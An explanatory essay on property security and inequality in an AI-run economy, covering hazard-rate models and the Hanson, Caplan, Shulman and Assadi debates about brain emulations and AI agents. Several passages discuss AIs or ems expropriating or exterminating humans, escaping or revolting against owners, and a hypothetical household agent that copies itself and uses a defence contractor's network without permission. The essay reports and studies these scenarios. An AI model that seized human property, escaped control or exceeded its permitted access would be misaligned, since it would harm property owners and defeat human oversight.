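# Whether an AI-driven economy would be volatile, insecure and winner-take-all

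## What would make an AI-run economy stable or unstable

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns them. No such economy exists yet, and forecasters disagree about how safe property would be in one. Some expect it to resemble a well-governed rich country today, only much richer. Courts would enforce contracts, theft would be rare, and anyone who had bought shares or land beforehand could live off the proceeds. Others expect new techniques to ruin established firms every few months, thieves and governments to take whatever they can reach, and whoever gets ahead first to end up with everything. The dispute was first about emulations (working software copies of particular human brains) and is now about AI systems of the kind that companies already sell.

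### Three claims that can come apart

The gloomier forecast combines three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false. Volatility means that prices, firms and techniques change abruptly. Insecurity means that owners lose their property, or that contracts fail because nobody can enforce them. An economy is winner-take-all if a few early owners end up with nearly everything.

An economy can have volatile markets and secure property, or calm markets and insecure property. Suppose a better product ruins the leading firm in a competitive market every two years. The old firm's shareholders keep their legal titles, and a court would still throw out a trespasser, but what they own is now worth very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from late 2025, Trammell and Patel expect more losses of this kind, because old equipment goes out of date sooner when technology advances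 faster. Property would be insecure despite calm markets in a farming country where the price of wheat hardly moves but the ruler confiscates one estate in twenty every year.

Winner-take-all outcomes do not need turmoil either, and Trammell and Patel's own forecast is the best example. They argue that accumulating capital (everything productive besides labour) tends to limit inequality today, because extra machines are of little use without workers and so push wages up. Once machines can fully replace workers, this effect disappears. Even if everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same interest and suffered no shocks to their wealth, they forecast that income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for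 South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned better returns, as they do now, the gap would keep growing.

In that scenario, wealth concentrates without any theft. Security even makes the concentration worse, because wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up large fortunes in the past, and a more stable world would have fewer such shocks. People worried about theft and people worried about concentration may therefore want opposite things.

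Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model in which AI makes it cheaper to coordinate many activities inside one company. Past a certain point, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate across many industries. That shift is volatile, but Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Three large firms that sell the same things can still undercut one another, and each might be owned by millions of shareholders.

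Property can also be insecure without theft, when its ownership was never clear. Beraja and Yuchtman's *Generalized Disruption* distinguishes AI's disruption of labour markets from its disruption of property rights over contested inputs, such as the online writing that developers use to train models or the street space that driverless cars need. Such inputs often become valuable before the law has settled who owns them.

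### What is new about AI as an economic actor

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying, selling or coding, with little supervision. It runs on a model, which is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. The large language models behind today's agents have hundreds of billions of weights. Developers produce the file by training a network to predict the next word of text, then training it further, for instance to give answers that human raters prefer. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The operator adds instructions, a memory, and the passwords and permissions that let the agent spend money or agree to a deal.

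An operator can duplicate a skilled AI agent by copying a file and adding chips, while raising and educating another skilled engineer takes about twenty-five years. The operator can also stop an agent, store its state and restart it months later, without paying wages in between. Agents on fast hardware also work faster than people can follow. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time.

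Unusually, an AI agent can negotiate contracts as a truck driver does, while a company owns its weights as it would own a truck. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, places such systems somewhere between instruments and subjects with interests of their own. Perrier also points out that standard economic theorems assume a fixed list of agents, an assumption that fails if agents can copy themselves, merge or split.

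Copying the skill does not copy the bank account, so somebody has to decide who owns the copy and who gets paid. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, built a small simulation to make the point. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 prepaid route-planning tasks that competed for four slots of computing time. Gurney and Morstatter ran it under three sets of rules:

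- Each copy became an independent supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay, which gave 40 economic participants.
- The original owner licensed the copy and took the payment, while a temporary program with no account did the task and disappeared. That left 24 participants and 64 short-lived workers.
- Each copy became a successor of the original and shared its duties, though it did not inherit its balance. That gave 40 participants again, with different debts to one another.

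The software did the same things in all three runs, down to the routes and completion times. Only the ownership, duties and payments differed. Because every task succeeded, the simulation doesn't show how the three systems would cope with a default or a theft, but it does show that the technology does not determine ownership.

Existing law has hardly begun to address how a victim can find out which AI agent did the damage and for whom, and without that information the victim has nobody to sue. A company must register a subsidiary, but an AI agent can create other agents with no registration and no record of the authority they act under (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection and calls in other companies' agents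 to help. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and some of the agents involved no longer exist.

### Who the holder is

If property is insecure in an AI-run economy, people, firms or AIs could lose what they own. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan pictures a world around 2100 in which AIs do basically all the work and humans live off land and company holdings. People in that position would have no wages, so losing their property would leave them with nothing to live on.

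If a thief copies a firm's model weights, the firm still has the original file, whereas a firm that loses a factory can no longer use it. But the firm whose weights were copied is no longer the only possible seller of the model.

Whether an AI could hold assets depends on laws that nobody has written yet. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. One makes a registered human or company answer for everything an agent does. The other follows the history of the corporation and lets an agent sue and be sued in its own name, which would require it to have assets that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues propose a middle course, a corporation that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and make contracts. If it went bankrupt, the AIs running it could cease to exist because they could no longer pay for the computing power they need.

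### The hazard rate

A single number, the hazard rate h, can describe all of these risks. It is the chance per unit of time that a holder loses an asset or ceases to exist, given that neither has happened yet. If h is constant, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−ht). At a hazard of 5% a year, 95% of holders survive the first year and 61% survive ten years. At 50% a year, 61% survive the first year and fewer than 1% survive ten.

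The hazard rate also gives a price. Suppose an asset pays a steady income of c a year, and the holder discounts the future at a rate r, meaning that a payment due at time t is worth exp(−rt) of the same payment today. The payment arrives only if the holder still has the asset, which has probability exp(−ht). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future time gives

value today = ∫ c · exp(−rt) · exp(−ht) dt = c/(r + h).

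A risk of loss therefore works just like a higher discount rate. With r at 5%, the figures are:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of still holding the asset after 10 years | Value today, in years of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 5% | 61% | 10 |
| 20% | 14% | 4 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.8 |

Most of the holder's loss comes from the first few percentage points of hazard. Raising the hazard from zero to 5% costs the holder ten years of income, and raising it from 5% to 50% costs only about eight more.

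The formula assumes that h never changes, but many fears about AI concern a dangerous transition rather than a permanent condition. If the hazard is 50% for two years and zero afterward, the same asset is worth about 7.9 years of income, more than four times its value under a permanent 50% hazard. The formula also assumes that each event takes the whole asset. If each event takes only a fraction k, kh replaces h.

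Obsolescence reduces an asset's value in the same way as the risk of theft. If the income shrinks at a steady rate d because better products keep arriving, the value becomes c/(r + h + d). The two problems need different remedies, because better policing lowers h but not d.

The harm a given hazard does also depends on how fast the rest of the economy moves. Trammell and Patel use an interest rate of 100% a year in one of their examples of a fully automated economy. At that rate, a 5% annual hazard reduces an asset's value by about 5%, compared with half at an interest rate of 5%. Likewise, if the economy's output doubled every month, 96% of holders facing a 50% annual hazard would survive each doubling.

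### Risk to one holder and risk to everyone

Two economies can have the same hazard rate but face very different kinds of danger. If a thousand holders each face a 5% hazard and their losses are independent, which is called idiosyncratic risk, about 49 of them lose out every year, and an insurer can plan for that. If the risk is aggregate, meaning that a single event hits all thousand at once, most years pass without any losses and then everybody is ruined together. The formula c/(r + h) gives each holder the same number in both cases.

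Insurance helps only with idiosyncratic risk, because an aggregate shock makes the insurer fail along with its customers. Even for idiosyncratic risk, insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a steady premium as large as the expected loss. To break even, an insurer must charge h times the asset's value each year, which is a share h/(r + h) of the income. With r at 5%, the premium takes half the income at a 5% hazard and 91% at a 50% hazard.

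AI could make risks that are now largely independent more likely to hit many firms at once. Human traders and managers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms all run copies of the same agent, their mistakes coincide. An investor who spreads money over a hundred companies may still be making one big bet if all hundred rely on the same model. The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion of share value in fifteen minutes. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar failure among AI agents could spread to the ordinary economy, and expect the agents' markets to be closely connected to it unless somebody deliberately builds barriers.

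### What each side predicts

The optimists mostly predict a low hazard rate, for humans as well as for AIs. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compares humans living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who respect property. If robots settle their own disputes under the same law that protects humans, Hanson expects the retirement to be long and comfortable. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings now could support many descendants if property rights are secure. The outcome depends heavily on that condition. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $148,000 in a century. But with a 5% annual hazard of losing the money, the chance of still having it after a century is about one in 148, so the expected sum is still $1,000.

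Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, predicts that AIs would leave human property alone even when they could easily take it, because each would fear that its own property would be taken next. This prediction depends on there being many AIs and on their gaining power gradually. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, expect that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries would encourage peaceful trade with humans, though they say these rights would not solve every problem.

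Trammell and Patel fit neither camp. They explore a world secure enough for fortunes to compound for generations, and they predict extreme concentration in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. A forecast of compounding fortunes depends on the assumption that property will remain secure.

The pessimists doubt this. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, argues that property titles are entries in government databases, backed by force, and that an AI far more powerful than any government would have no reason to honour them. Lermen accepts that many AIs might work out rules for respecting one another's property, but sees no reason why those rules would include humans. The hazard rate could then be low for nearly every property holder in the economy, while the human holders faced almost certain ruin.

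## Hanson's brain-emulation economy and the dispute over its stability

The most detailed forecast of an economy run by software minds comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He sketched it in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and developed it at length in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The workers in this economy are emulations, or ems. To make one, technicians scan a person's brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model of them on a computer. If the model is good enough, the em behaves as that person would, and an employer can persuade it to take a job.

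Hanson assumes that brain emulations ("ems") are cheap to copy and can run at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. AI has instead advanced much further than brain scanning, so the scenario is now of interest mainly for its economics and for the dispute it started over stability.

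### Cheap copies, low wages and monthly doubling

In 1994 Hanson explained the fall in wages with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to find its own job and live on its wages, so she agrees if she expects those wages to make its life worth living. If lawyers earn more than that, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and still be glad to exist. She keeps agreeing until lawyers' pay drops to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. A few people who think as she does are enough to bring down wages across the profession, and a large share of the lawyers will then be copies of one person.

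Hanson expects that once employers can choose among about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Ems would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. They would be poor and have little free time, but they would not go hungry or get ill, and their virtual surroundings could be as attractive as they liked.

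Growth would be very fast because factories could turn out workers as quickly as machines. Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month for the economy, after making two estimates. The first extrapolates from history. The book's opening chapters put the economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years among foragers, 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. The second estimate starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the remaining parts took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

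Bryan Caplan, an economist and friend of Hanson's, disputed both estimates in a review on Econlib in June 2016. Caplan pointed to bottlenecks such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He argued that obstacles can delay a new era, but that someone would eventually remove them because a city that did so could soon dominate the world. Still, two earlier jumps are limited evidence for a third, and Hanson concedes that the historical pattern is only a weak clue. A printer that makes half its own parts is also poor evidence of how fast anyone could duplicate a chip factory. Most of the dispute over stability would remain even if both estimates were wrong, because it depends more on how fast ems think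 than on how fast the economy grows.

If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, because each earlier era ended after roughly seven to ten doublings.

The labour market in this world is close to winner-take-all. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. But if wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a clan could do most of the world's legal work and still own very little. The gains go to whoever already owns shares, land or patents, which at the start means humans. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall while the total amount rises fast. He calls these humans marginal, but Caplan objects that people who own most of the economy are "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".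 Humans would stay in charge only if the ems continued to honour their property rights.

### What would keep order among ems

An em may have little to lose by cheating a customer, because its owner or clan may end it tomorrow anyway. But its clan has a lot to lose, since customers who distrust one copy will distrust the others. Hanson therefore expects lenders to lend to clans and courts to hold clans liable for what their members do, which gives each clan a reason to police itself. The 1994 essay had already suggested that lenders could refuse every copy in a family if one had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. It also suggested that a court could punish all copies for the crime of one, preferably by a fine, which the family could insure itself against. The weak point is favouritism, since an em auditor may go easy on a firm whose managers are copies of the auditor.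 Hanson thinks ems would need strong rules against this.

Investigators would also have better evidence than they do now. Ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an investigator could consult a copy from just before an alleged fraud to find out what the accused knew and intended. Tiny identification tags would make stolen goods easier to trace. The police could also use a "spur", a copy of an em made for a few hours' work, which would read private files, report any crime it found and then end without revealing anything else it had read.

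These tools protect owners from their neighbours better than from their rulers. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, because a leader could think faster than the citizens and fill positions of trust with spurs (short-lived copies) of itself. The risk of confiscation could therefore rise even as burglary became rare.

Consent given in advance is another source of order. Before making a copy, an em would settle the terms of the copy's life, including what it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. The copy would remember having just agreed to these terms. Hanson expects most ems to regard the ending of a spur as something they will not remember, rather than as a death. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, objects that each copy would be a fully aware person who might change its mind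 when the time came. The review also suggests that a revolt might fail, because a copy with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little left for planning an escape.

Hanson's argument for the safety of humans dates from a 1994 essay. He reasoned that short people could kill all the tall people, but don't because they know that blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore advised letting uploads (the essay's word for ems) live among ordinary people and borrow and trade through the same institutions, and warned against treating them as property. *Prefer Law to Values* later extended this reasoning to robots in general.

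### The dangers Hanson admits

Hanson expects brain emulations ("ems") to fear the death of one copy much less than humans fear death, but to fear "mind theft", the theft of a copy of their mental state. He wrote in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates into working for them in secret. Some ems might therefore insist on physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if opened, and might refuse to travel as data.

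Hanson calls mind theft a threat to the economic order as well as to the victim. Clans recover training costs by charging more for a copy than it costs to run, as software companies do, but a thief pays only for the hardware. The thief would keep three quarters of the earnings of a trained em that earns four times its hardware cost, but only a sixth if competition had pushed its pay down to 1.2 times that cost. Low wages would therefore protect ordinary ems from theft, just as Hanson argues they would remove most of the profit from slavery. Ems with rare and expensive skills would be the most exposed.

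Copying also multiplies the opportunities for theft. Suppose a clan has a million copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a given year. If those chances are independent, the clan has a 63% chance of losing at least one copy that year, and a thief needs only one to make more.

Hanson expects poverty to make ems more warlike and age to make them less so. Because most ems live in a few huge cities, he expects fewer small wars but more big ones. Ems with backups need not fear dying in battle, though they would fear the destruction of the hardware they run on. A shift from small wars to big ones turns idiosyncratic risk into aggregate risk, which insurers cannot cover.

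Retirees would be the people most exposed to such a collapse. Hanson expects an em's mind to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. The em can then retire by slowing down. The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so a retiree at a thousandth of human speed costs a millionth as much as a worker at a thousand times human speed. Modest savings would support it indefinitely, as long as somebody kept the computers running and honoured its claim to those savings. Slow retirees and humans do no work that the ems need, and Hanson says a collapse or big revolution could kill both. He says their lifespans depend mainly on how stable em civilisation is.

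### The same danger on three clocks

Whether such a civilisation counts as stable depends partly on how one measures time. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience about 1,000 years in each calendar year. If the economy doubled every month, the em would see it double once in 83 subjective years. That is growth of less than 1% a year, much slower than ours, and Hanson concludes that the em world would seem more stable than our own. A typical em could have a century-long career without much retraining. Slower ems would see their jobs change faster, and a human would see entire industries come and go within a year.

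The risk of collapse converts the same way. If the hazard rate is h per calendar year, an em running s times faster than a human faces a hazard of h/s per subjective year, and an economy that doubles every T years faces a hazard of hT per doubling. A hazard of x over a given period corresponds to a collapse probability of 1 − exp(−x) in that period. If each monthly doubling carries a 2% risk, the economy has a 0.98¹² = 78.5% chance of surviving a year, so the annual risk is about 21.5%. A 10% risk per calendar year is only about 0.01% per subjective year for a typical em.

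| Constant risk | Per monthly doubling | Per calendar year | Per subjective year at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per doubling | 2% | 21.5% | 0.024% |
| 10% per calendar year | 0.9% | 10% | 0.011% |
| 30% per calendar year | 2.9% | 30% | 0.036% |
| 0.5% per 30-year em generation | 1.4% | 15% | 0.017% |

How stable a civilisation seems depends on how fast the observer's mind runs. A civilisation with a 10% risk of collapse per calendar year lasts about nine and a half years on average. A typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience that as some 9,500 years, longer than all of recorded history. A retired em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as three and a half days.

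The interest rate also affects how much investors care about future losses. In 1994 Hanson noted that any given rate would seem smaller to fast uploads, but that market rates should rise if uploads could also build wealth faster. If interest keeps pace with monthly doubling, a 2% risk of loss per doubling lowers an asset's value by only about 3%. That would matter little to someone who cared only about money, but a human who might die in the collapse has more reason to worry, because they would not live to use the higher returns.

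Caplan used the speed at which ems live to argue against Hanson's hope that they would leave human owners alone. He estimated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be about 40%, because ems live through millennia in that time. That figure implies about a hundred em generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed and with 30-year generations, there would be only 33, and the risk would fall to 15% a year, which is still alarming.

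Hanson did not really dispute the danger. In his reply to Caplan, he wrote that "a reasonable hope" is very different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two. The two debated in public in October 2016, and Caplan later reported on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation at 30%. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant at most 30%. At a typical em's speed, that ceiling works out at about 1% per 30-year generation, twice the 0.5% that Caplan had assumed for the sake of argument. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Hanson's is for extermination and Caplan's is for expropriation, but Hanson's upper limit is high enough to allow for Caplan's example.

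The remaining dispute is over which rate stays constant when minds speed up. Suppose a human society has a 0.1% chance each year of a revolution that ruins its property owners. If revolutions are limited by physical tasks such as building weapons and moving armies, a society of ems might keep roughly the same risk per calendar year. If they are limited by thinking and plotting, a society that runs 1,000 times faster goes through a thousand years of politics each calendar year, and the annual risk becomes 63%. Human property seems closer to the second case than human bodies are, because a new government can cancel share registers at em speed but needs physical machines to hurt anyone. However, police and courts speed up along with the plotters. Caplan's calculation simply assumes that the risk per generation stays the same.

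### Caplan's choice between docile and dangerous ems

Caplan didn't expect ems to rebel. In a shorter post from the same month, his forecast depends on whether the software minds are robot-like or human-like. If they are robot-like, biological humans stay in charge of politics and business and have nothing to fear. If they are human-like, they will probably do terrible things to the first humans who meet them. Within a few of their own generations, the ems would have a separate identity and separate friends, and they would vastly outnumber owners who contributed nothing. Caplan thinks the risk would grow over time, so the 0.5% risk per generation would not stay constant.

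Caplan expected ems to be docile, because employers would choose to copy humble workaholics. In July 2016 Caplan went further and argued on Econlib that ems would be slaves. On this view, the only selfish reason to pay a worker rather than own one is that employers can't tell how much the worker can do. With ems they could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and then holding every other copy to the best performance. An organised revolt would be unlikely, because employers would have selected ems for docility.

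This version of the em economy can be very secure for human owners, while the ems own nothing, not even themselves. Hanson rejected it on grounds of productivity, arguing that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour and that nobody motivates the few hundred most productive people alive by torturing them. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that it offered no rationale for expecting all ems to be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities. His objection is reasonable for lawyers and engineers but weaker for the simple hour-long tasks that spurs would often do. The 1994 essay adds another concern, that slaves are among the groups most likely to revolt.

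### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that an economy of separate, self-interested ems would last. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Superorganisms' first advantage is productivity. People work much better when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an em in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, so that no computing time went to tired workers. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems that cared about their own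 survival would try to escape.

Where wages barely cover hardware, a small advantage of this kind is enough to drive others out. If a superorganism gets 20% more work out of each computer than its rivals, it can afford to bid the rent up to the full value of what it produces. An ordinary em then earns only about 83% of what it costs to run. Shulman applies the argument to ems that depend on wages. An em with enough savings could survive as long as its property was secure.

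Shulman also argues that the incentive to pirate a well-trained em would be unprecedented, because em labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today. The em would also be tempted to copy itself, and could do so until wages collapsed and nobody recovered the cost of training. Courts would struggle to prevent either kind of copying, but members of a superorganism would refrain from excess copying out of loyalty. Loyalty would help less once an outsider had stolen a member. The stolen copy might refuse to work, but the thief could keep restarting it from the same saved state and try a different threat or lie each time.

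Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons that let whichever strikes first destroy the other completely, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. A 90% chance of death would deter self-interested individuals. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members as it built new hardware from the spoils. If its population doubled every month, it would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months.

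The example is less convincing if there are more than two powers. An attacker that loses nine tenths of its computers as well as its inhabitants shrinks to a tenth of its former size relative to every country that stayed out of the war. If economies double every month, it might never catch up. Hanson's remark that ems would fear war's destruction applies to superorganisms too. Still, Shulman identifies a real weakness in deterrence, which works today partly because leaders and soldiers do not want to die.

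If economies double in weeks, Shulman expects a country that allowed superorganisms to quickly outgrow those that banned them, and perhaps to disarm them. The alternative is an agreement between superorganisms, which could verify compliance more easily because they can copy and reset their members. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would work inside a program whose code everyone could read. Any inspector could report a violation. Messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent codes, and the organisers would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry military secrets home. Rivals could then let inspectors in everywhere, and enough such agreements would create a single world authority, which Shulman, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a singleton.

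A singleton would end the wars and the ruinous competition, but it would also concentrate power as far as possible. Shulman points out that the authority might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. Either way, the risk to owners becomes aggregate, because everyone's property depends on the same rulers. Shulman also expects the period before a singleton to be dangerous, because competitors would feel pressure to adopt changes to em minds that raised output but risked insanity or altered values.

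### Hanson's reply: property, contract and trade

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that much older methods can achieve most of these gains. Farming societies managed with property, contracts and trade, even though farmers have long faced starvation if they could not live off their land and more efficient neighbours have often out-competed them. Ems could agree in advance to the terms of short lives. This would require some selection for people who accept such bargains peacefully, but much less than selecting for people devoted to a superorganism.

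Loyalty within a clan would not replace property rights either. A clan whose members never stole from one another would still need protection against other clans, which might rob or enslave it. Once ems had built courts for that purpose, using them within the clan as well would cost little extra.

Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. Organisms and firms have much more internal loyalty than species and nations, which suggests that maintaining it gets harder with scale. Ems that work in different places adapt to their tasks, and their values may drift along with their skills. Replacing them all with copies of one master version would stop the drift, but it would also discard what each had learned. The master version might be the best em for the average job and still do every particular job worse than a specialist. Hanson concedes that copies trained together for one kind of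 work could coordinate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to produce a group the size of a civilisation.

Hanson seems to be right about productivity. In *The Age of Em*, most ems at any moment are spurs, which cut costs by a factor of two or three. His economy therefore already includes much of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice, and the spurs accept it because of an earlier agreement and a relaxed view of death. Hanson's reply on piracy and war is weaker, because contracts cannot protect against a thief whom no court can find, and no court has authority over two hostile states. He accepts that coordination brings huge gains in war and answers only that groups can coordinate without sharing values. Armies do so today, but most soldiers will not accept a 90% chance of death for a better strategic position.

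So the dispute depends heavily on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) reached much the same conclusion. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but expect it to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are still slow enough to make its effects gradual. Hanson treats the case where computers are harder to secure as a variation on his main scenario. It seems to deserve more weight, because ems run on computers, and an intruder who controls the computer controls the em and everything it owns.

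A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also objected that some groups of copies would spend their income on comfort, while others would put everything into work and competition. The comfortable groups would have to defend their property against harder-working rivals for ever, and the attacks might come through software, propaganda or politics as well as by force. Another participant replied by assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law between groups. The first answered that any system is feasible under that assumption, and that a monopoly of power leads back to a singleton. Human societies have had such monopolies for centuries without a world government, so a monopoly of power need not lead to a singleton. But Hanson's argument does depend on enforcement, because property and contracts are easy substitutes for shared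 values only where somebody already enforces them.

### Which steps depend on human-like minds

Much of Hanson's economic analysis applies to any software that can do people's jobs, whether or not it resembles a person. Owners will add copies until the next one earns no more than its hardware costs. Competition lowers an em's standard of living because an em has to live on its pay, but an AI that belongs to a company earns money for the company, so competition cuts profit margins instead. The prediction of fast growth also applies to such AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's post, quotes a later piece in which Hanson still expects the economy to double every few months or faster, after a transition lasting roughly a decade.

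The problem of mind theft applies almost unchanged to AI, since a thief could make a million copies of a stolen file of model weights, just as with a stolen emulation. The difference is that the victim is usually a company that loses customers rather than a person who fears torture.

The long, calm careers of ems don't carry over to ordinary AI models. They depend on the assumption that nobody can improve em minds much, which lets a skill stay useful for a subjective century. Developers can retrain or replace an ordinary AI model whenever they find a better method. Its skills may then be out of date within a few months of calendar time, and running it faster would not help.

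Clan liability applies only partly to AI agents. Copies of one AI model share its faults, so bad behavior by one is evidence that the others might behave badly too. But the copies may work for thousands of unrelated customers under different instructions, with no shared assets that a court could collect. Consent in advance is harder to apply to AI agents. An em keeps to its terms partly because it remembers accepting them and understands promises as a human does. An AI agent's operator sets the terms alone and must rely on training to make the agent follow them.

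Hanson's case for the safety of human owners combines sympathy with self-interest. Ems would have human friends, human memories and some gratitude towards the people who made their world. Other AIs might have none of these, but the argument from self-interest might still apply to them, because an AI needs only foresight to fear damaging a legal system on which its own property depends.

Shulman's argument is stronger in one respect when applied to AI agents, because their operators already copy, stop and restart them routinely and do not need consent to delete them. To show that people might consent to deletion, Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Somewhat more than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. Hanson's objection about specialised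 copies still applies, since a model adapted to one job may be worse at another.

AI copies that share the same weights might all obey one developer, each obey a different customer, or pursue aims that nobody intended. Caplan expected employers to get docile workers by choosing docile people to copy. Other kinds of AI have to be trained to be docile, and a mistake in that training would affect every copy.

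## Whether AIs would gain from respecting property

An AI that is neither kind nor obedient might still leave human property alone if stealing it would put the AI's own property at risk. Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* is an early argument for relying on that kind of self-interest. Hanson compares robots to immigrants, and argues that a country does best with newcomers who are capable and keep the law. In his view, it has little reason to care what they want as long as they get it by trading. Their tastes matter only in minor ways, for instance if they crowd the hiking trails that the natives like. Hanson therefore thought that two other groups were worrying about the wrong thing. Most of the undergraduates in a class he asked wanted robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived, while experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but insisted on giving them the right values.

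*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that AIs that wanted humans to do well would be far better than AIs that merely traded with them. That is surely true, but it doesn't help anyone who has tried to build such AIs and failed. A bigger gap in Hanson's argument is that it doesn't explain why robots would keep humans within their legal system once humans had no useful work to offer. Guive Assadi has tried to explain this.

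### Why a robber might fear being next

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because each expects the others to follow it. The main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks fear matters more. If they seized Alaskans' property, people in every other state would wonder who was next. Even those who kept everything would find less to buy, because people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing.

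AIs would not need human instincts to follow this reasoning. Assadi notes that many hunter-gatherer bands punish a skilled hunter who keeps the meat, first with ridicule and sometimes eventually with murder. People adopted strong private property later because it helped them coordinate, and AIs could adopt it for the same reason.

Assadi uses War Communism to show what happens when property is not respected. Under this policy, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and abolished private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the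 Bolsheviks robbed the people who ran the factories and grew the grain, whereas humans in an AI-run economy might only collect rent and dividends. In that case, robbing them would not directly stop any work.

Daniel Filan pressed this point in the AXRP interview. Assadi answered by imagining weak, middling and strong AIs that all still have jobs after humans have lost theirs. The weak AIs can expect to become obsolete next. If the other AIs have by then established that anyone who becomes obsolete loses their savings, the weak AIs will lose theirs too, so they have a reason to defend the humans' savings now. The strong AIs may not fear this themselves, but they buy work from the weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher pay after seeing humans robbed.

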